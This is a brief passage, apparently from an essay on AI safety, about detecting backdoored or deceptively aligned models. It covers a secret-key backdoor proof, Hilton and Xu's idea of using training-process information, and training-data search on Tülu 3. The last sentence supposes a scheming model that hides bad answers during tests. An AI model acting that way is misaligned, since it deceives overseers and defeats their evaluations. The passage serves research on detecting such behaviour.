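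The attacker in that proof uses a secret key, and a defender who had the key could easily detect the backdoor. Developers have comparable information because they can observe the whole training process. Hilton and Xu suggest that this information might make deceptive alignment detectable even where inspecting the finished model fails. It has already helped with natural triggers, since researchers explained Tülu 3's habits by searching its published training data. But that search started from a known bad answer, and a scheming model would avoid giving one in a test.
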